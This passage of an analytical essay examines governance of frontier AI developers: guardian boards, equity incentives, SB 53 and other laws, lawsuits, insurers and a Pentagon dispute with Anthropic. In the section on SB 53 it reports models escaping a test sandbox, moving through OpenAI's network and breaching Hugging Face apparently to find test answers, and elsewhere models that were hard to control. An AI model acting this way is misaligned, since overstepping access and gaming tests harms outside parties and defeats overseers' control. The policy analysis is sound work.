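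The parties also dispute whose conduct caused the breakdown. Unilever accused Mittal of a reckless focus on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Magnum has since called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The directors voted unanimously after a fact-finding mission that began in 2019, according to van den Hoek.

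Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott lay outside the historical mission, which focused on issues such as sustainable farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan. But the company's articles of incorporation also mention eliminating injustices in "international communities". Each side could read the text as supporting its view. Regardless of who was right about the licence, this supports Fried and Reiter's premise about open-ended missions.

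Their claim that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Zinger had sold the ice cream for more than 30 years and would presumably have continued. The directors' decision gave Zinger a permanent right to sell it, in place of a licence that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew. This was a setback, but a smaller one than if the decision had led to sales where there had been none.

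The phrase "double trouble" overstates the harm to OpenAI's investors, whose money the directors endangered without causing a lasting loss. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that a share sale in February 2024, three months after the directors dismissed and reinstated Altman, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Fried and Reiter's claim about the mission is stronger, since several safety-minded researchers later left, but it assumes that safety was among the directors' motives.

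We can't tell from three companies how often guardians cause a crisis. Ben & Jerry's operated under its agreement for 21 years before the public break, and OpenAI has had only one crisis of this kind since it took in investors in 2019. Fried and Reiter give no comparable rate for ordinary companies, whose boards also dismiss chief executives and start expensive disputes.

Later events suggest that Ben & Jerry's is as much a case of weak guardians as of reckless ones. Fried and Reiter class its directors as fully insulated from investors, yet Magnum removed three of them by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the removal is under legal challenge and that Unilever had treated the directors as irremovable for over four years. The judge has since dismissed much of that challenge. Van den Hoek had found formal control of the board "surprisingly resilient", but she published in spring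 2025, months before Magnum removed the directors. The owner controlled the money, the chief executive and most of the business, and over time it got its way on nearly everything important, as the too-little argument predicts.

The two criticisms are therefore compatible. Guardians with strong legal rights but little practical power may give in for years, then take a step they can't carry through. They are more likely to succeed with powers they can use without much help from others. Dismissing a chief executive works only if the staff accept a successor, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without anyone building or selling anything. Staff can still leave in protest, but a halt gives them less reason to leave than the loss of a popular leader does.

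Fried and Reiter prefer a termination clause like the one in Anthropic's trust. They expect it to deter unreasonable guardians, and they doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger. But they wrote before Anthropic's listing made the founders' unanimous approval necessary. Outside investors can therefore no longer use the clause on their own. Fried and Reiter also warn that guardians at one or two developers may achieve little if rivals without guardians take up the abandoned projects.

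### Companies that foundations control

Foundations and trusts have controlled large companies for decades without such crises, which might seem to answer both criticisms. Fried and Reiter describe four well-known examples:

| Company | Who controls the votes | Where the profits go | Outside investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | A school, and other shareholders | Yes |
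| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most directors | Medical research and other causes, and other shareholders | Yes |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | Mainly a charitable foundation | No |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the voting shares | A nonprofit | No |

At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, profit funds the mission. Hershey's trustees must keep money flowing to the school, so they want much the same from the chocolate business as any other shareholder. Their interests can still diverge, and Fried and Reiter cite a study that found costs when trustees followed their own preferences. But the trustees have no duty to stop the company from selling its best product.

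Patagonia is a closer parallel to AI developers because its environmental purpose can conflict with selling more clothes. Its founding family gave the company away in 2022, so no investor can object when the company puts that purpose ahead of sales. A frontier developer can't easily copy this, since it needs far more capital than a clothing company and has to offer investors something in return.

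Studies have found that foundation-controlled companies do relatively well financially, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The studies suggest that these companies do better if the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers and feel like owners. OpenAI has little such distance, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. According to the note, it is doubtful that Anthropic's trustees can feel like owners, because they serve one-year terms and two left early. However, the terms are renewable, and the trust's chair has served since 2023.

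These findings show that a company can prosper without ordinary shareholders in charge. They provide little evidence about whether a guardian would give up profit to prevent harm. Medicines regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk's drugs are safe enough to sell, so its foundation can concentrate on being a good owner. People expect the guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic to do part of a regulator's job, acting against the interests of companies that the guardians also want to succeed. The OpenAI Foundation's incentives are especially mixed because, like Hershey's trust, it funds its charitable work from the company's success.

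### Staff with a stake in the share price

An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a steady company to a risky one, because they would lose their job if the company failed. Stock changes this by offering a huge gain if a risky strategy succeeds. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure than most people, since a competitor would quickly hire them. OpenAI's staff had an immediate financial worry too when the board dismissed Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and that some were considering writing their holdings down to zero.

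The note suggests linking stock awards to safety. An employee might receive more shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it hadn't. But whoever measured safety would strongly influence everyone's pay, so the note suggests giving that task to an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. The worst harms might also appear long after the three years, and people who lose money for every accident have a reason not to report one.

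A company could instead pay staff more in cash and raise the money through unusual bonds. With one type, the company doesn't have to repay the bondholders if it meets its social goals. Another turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake in the company. Either would discourage staff and investors from pressing for profit at the mission's expense. The main objection in the note is that too few people would buy such bonds, and this objection is much stronger now that frontier developers need such large sums.

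Equity can also keep people quiet. OpenAI's former agreements with departing employees could do this by putting critics' vested shares at risk. Suppose a former researcher owns $5 million of stock and publicly reports a danger. If the report lowers the share price by 1%, the researcher loses $50,000. Under the former agreements, the researcher could have lost all $5 million.

Such a clause can silence people who don't know whether the company will enforce it, even if the company never does. This matters to guardians because former employees are among the few people who know what managers may have left out of a report and no longer depend on those managers for promotion.

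### Staff who think the models are unsafe

Employees' interest in a high share price does not determine what they will do. On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training.

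The report deserves to be taken seriously because people who own stock in their company usually gain nothing by describing its next product as too dangerous to sell. But it drew on more than two dozen sources, and Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so we don't know how many employees share these fears. Talk of models too powerful to release can also impress investors, although reports that a company can't control its own models seem less likely to.

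OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A guardian whose main power is to halt releases would have little say over an internal model, even though the company's own researchers might be using it every day to build the next one.

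Worried employees could help a guardian by explaining which test results to ask for and supporting a delay that managers opposed. They would find it harder to act together than Altman's supporters did in 2023, when nearly the whole staff wanted the same thing and Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Employees who fear the strongest models disagree about whether to repair them or stop training, and a rival that hired them might be building similar models. If the most worried employees resign, the guardians lose their best-informed supporters, and those who remain are more likely to favour a release.

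## Enforcement from outside: law, courts, insurers and industry bodies

Since January 2026, California law has protected staff who assess catastrophic risks at frontier developers from retaliation if they give the state's attorney general evidence that a model is unsafe. The same law requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies.

### When a company's policy becomes a duty

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million the year before. The company must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident such as a biological attack or an unsupervised cyberattack.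 The company chooses its own tests and safeguards, so it doesn't have to promise a filter, for example. If it does promise one in its framework and then switches it off, the attorney general can seek a fine.

SB 53 therefore changes who can enforce a safety policy and the penalty for breaching it, but hardly affects who can change the policy. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it could release a model under the weaker framework before disclosing the change. A developer can also choose which document it must legally follow. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so California can't necessarily enforce every promise in the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

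The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for protection against such a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, as it had explained in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies.

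OpenAI may always have meant its rule this way, but if a company can decide what its rule means in a launch document, it keeps much of the freedom that the law was supposed to remove. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework on those grounds. A court that read the framework as the Midas Project did could therefore fine OpenAI for an honest mistake. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no penalty has become public.

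The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. A product engineer who notices that a filter is off has to rely on California's general labour law. If a protected employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports, which limits the effect of clauses like the one in OpenAI's old departure agreements.

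Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. This means a board can learn of a problem that a manager left out of a presentation. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they would not automatically see these reports.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the reports.

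The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not their own policies commit them to it. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to comply with the act in another way.

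| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What a developer discloses | Framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Full documents to regulators, summaries to the public where needed |
| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
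| May it weaken its framework? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, with reasons, but the duty to reduce risk remains |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
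| Whistleblowers | Special protection for risk staff | General labour law | General EU whistleblower rules |

The biggest practical difference is that a developer in the EU still has a duty to control the risk after it changes its own rules. Suppose a developer deletes a rule requiring an evaluator's approval before release. In California, it has complied once it publishes the new text and its reasons. In the EU, the Commission can still ask how the developer now controls the risk, run its own tests on the model, and restrict the model or order it off the market if the answer is inadequate. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months and has announced no fines under them so far.

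### What the fines are worth

SB 53 fully covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue for the year. For OpenAI, which reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, that fine would have equaled roughly 40 minutes of revenue. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation would have equaled about two hours of revenue, and an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would have been about $390 million.

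A promise binds a company only if the expected penalty exceeds what the company would gain by breaking it. If releasing a model early is worth $50 million, a single California fine wouldn't deter the company even if enforcement were certain. The European fine would deter it if the chance of enforcement were above 13%. Several violations could multiply the American fines, but one release would have to involve dozens of violations before the fines exceeded the gain.

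SB 53 may still influence companies more than its fines alone would. Once a company has a legal duty to follow its framework, its lawyers have a reason to get involved when a product team proposes an exception. A finding that the company broke its own rules would also help others sue it. However, these effects depend on clear rules, and the law gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

### Whether Congress will override the states

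Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law; that would require an act of Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a House draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would largely replace one disclosure law with another and suspend the states' power to write stricter ones.

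Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, which no US regulator can do now. A state that cared mainly about catastrophic risk might reasonably give up SB 53 in exchange for that federal power, if the agency had the staff and independence to use it. Congress had enacted neither draft by the start of December 2026, so California's law remained in force.

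### The incident that SB 53 missed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like the kind of event SB 53 was meant for. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could reach the internet, moved between machines in OpenAI's network and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test.

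Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is a little narrower than that. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the state could argue that some of what happened was reportable, though it would have to prove both the deception and the higher risk. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, calls the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

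State officials responded with their existing powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama then issued a subpoena. After the joint demand but before the subpoena, OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The states' demand may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI also had an embarrassing security failure to repair and a share listing to protect.

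California also began to build a system of outside inspection. Two laws signed on 9 September set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and create a register of AI auditors, due by January 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but neither the laws nor the order helps with models that companies are testing today.

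### Two lawsuits in November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's public benefit corporation on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He sued under two old, general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. Press accounts do not list SB 53 among the complaint's legal grounds.

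Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

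OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it is a weak defence, because a company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a danger well known throughout its industry.

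The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic mesh implants by counting a very large number of misleading communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

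A court order could matter more than the money. If a judge ordered OpenAI to isolate its test environments and monitor them continuously, the company would risk contempt of court if it dropped those methods to meet a deadline. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Economists make the same argument about externalities. However, public nuisance law was not written for computer networks, and OpenAI can argue that most of the harm Attorney General Bonta fears has not happened.

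Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that this suit also relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

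Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that an unfair practice cost them money or property, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023 by accepting that staff time spent responding to such a practice can count. Even so, a judge may be reluctant to stop an entire branch of research under a consumer protection law. The nonprofits' strongest point is that their suit covers five rivals, so an order would not simply let a less careful company take the lead. Both cases are at the first stage, and no court has ruled on the merits of either.

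### What listed companies tell investors

Anthropic's stock market listing also gave public investors a reason to read its safety statements closely. Buyers in a public offering can sue a company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in its registration statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over later statements under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

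Anthropic's liability to shareholders could be far larger than California's fines. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83. If a false claim about its safeguards came to light and the price fell to $74.70, the loss on those shares would be about $9.4 billion. Anthropic could reduce its liability by proving that other news caused part of the fall, but even a tenth of that loss would be nearly a thousand times the largest single fine under SB 53.

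Whether investors can sue over a company's safety statement depends largely on its wording. "Our filter reads every answer" is a factual claim that someone could prove false. "We believe our safeguards are strong" is an opinion, which is generally misleading only if the company did not believe it or left out facts that undercut its basis. "We intend to wait for an evaluator's approval" describes a plan. Federal law protects forecasts and plans if the company also gives meaningful warnings about what could change them. Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection, but judges apply a similar doctrine of their own to a prospectus.

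Cautious wording therefore both preserves a company's freedom and reduces its legal risk. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", which would make it hard for investors to argue that the company misled them by missing one. A lawyer protecting the company would probably recommend more phrases like this. But the law limits this tactic. Alphabet warned investors that security flaws could harm its business when it allegedly already knew of one in its Google+ social network. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, a developer that warns that its models "could" escape a test may mislead investors if one already has.

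Securities law also protects shareholders rather than the public, compensating them when the truth lowers the share price. If a company honestly announces that it is removing an expensive safety filter and its shares rise, investors have no loss to sue over, even if the public is in more danger.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Industries sometimes police themselves, and two American examples had very different results. In 1984, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's main association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on topics including pollution, process safety and emergency planning. Members had to pledge to follow the codes, but at first the association did not send outside inspectors or punish members that ignored them.

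Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the government's register of toxic releases. They compared members' facilities with those of other chemical companies in the programme's early years, adjusting for size and type of production. Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Companies with worse records were more likely to join, and they could share the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

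Later work only partly confirms this. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. However, their companion study found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants. An explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. This suggests that companies used the codes where doing so also protected themselves. The association later required outside certification, so the early results don't show how well the stricter programme works.

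The nuclear industry set up a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including staff from other power companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. The team grades the plant, and chief executives learn one another's results at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant down.

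INPO needed that agency's backing. For years it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting adequate changes. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top leaders soon left. Joseph Rees, who recounts this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats the Commission as essential to INPO's authority. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1990s than in 1980, but the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO's work doesn't explain the whole decline.

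| Condition | Responsible Care, early 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect | No | Yes, regularly | Beginning at Anthropic and promised at OpenAI |
| A bad result costs money | No | Yes, through insurance | No |
| A regulator can stop operations for safety | In some cases | Yes | In the EU market, but not generally in the US |
| Every company pays for one company's accident | No | Yes, by law | No |
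| Companies compete directly | Yes | Hardly, in INPO's early years | Yes, intensely |

The AI industry would find the last two rows hardest to match. After a serious nuclear accident, federal law can require every operator to pay more than $150 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened, so careful operators have a strong financial reason to worry about careless ones. Power companies in the 1980s also mostly served separate regions, so one could show another how a safety system worked without losing customers. An AI developer that showed a rival its unreleased model might lose its lead.

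AI developers share some of the consequences of an accident. The Hugging Face attack brought regulation closer for all of them, and the nonprofits sued five companies although only one had caused the attack. But a developer can hope that a rival's disaster will discredit only the rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, has the right members to play the role that INPO plays in the nuclear industry, but it has no power to inspect them or cut off their insurance.

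### Why insurers have not filled the gap

Insurance could make a company consider harm before it happens. Suppose courts made a company liable for all $10 million of harm that the hypothetical chatbot filter prevents each year, instead of only $1 million. An insurer could then offer to cut the premium by, for example, $5 million in return for proof that the filter was running. Since the filter costs $2 million a year, the company would save $3 million by keeping it. The insurer would also have a reason to check every year, even after the manager who ordered the filter had left.

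So far, insurers have mostly moved away from this role. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer policies that excluded AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. OpenAI had reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million, far less than the billions it might owe in large lawsuits, and had considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself.

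Insurers' caution about AI is understandable. Car insurers can predict next year's claims because they have decades of records and because one driver's accident rarely causes another's. AI has a short record of losses, and thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could lead them all to make claims on the same day. Losses from a catastrophe could also exceed the assets of both the developer and its insurer.

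A few specialists insure narrower risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges cover for businesses that sell or use them. This could help keep filters against bad advice or leaked data in use, which customers already have reason to pay for. It offers little protection against a model that helps someone build a weapon. Nuclear insurance works partly because federal law requires operators to carry it and adds a shared fund for damage beyond the insurance limit, and no comparable law applies to frontier AI.

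### When the government wants fewer safeguards

Outside pressure can also push a developer to be less careful, contrary to what all these measures assume. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, applied such pressure to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court ruling.

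In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

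The department has a serious argument that an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. If a company can restrict a military system in ways the law does not, a tool may fail commanders during an operation. But the department could have addressed this risk by buying from another company. Its designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so refusing cost Anthropic much more than one contract.

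Anthropic challenged two legal designations in different courts, winning one case and losing the other. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge considered it "unlawful retaliation" and did not think the company's products posed a meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

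The September decision left the August ruling from San Francisco in place because it did not arise from an appeal of that ruling, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge. But winning one case could not restore the company's military business while the other designation stood.

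A developer watching this would learn that if it keeps a safeguard, it can lose a customer and its customers' customers, and spend months in court. State law offers little help, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. If a developer accepted a military contract that required it to remove a filter, California could not use SB 53 to make it put the filter back.
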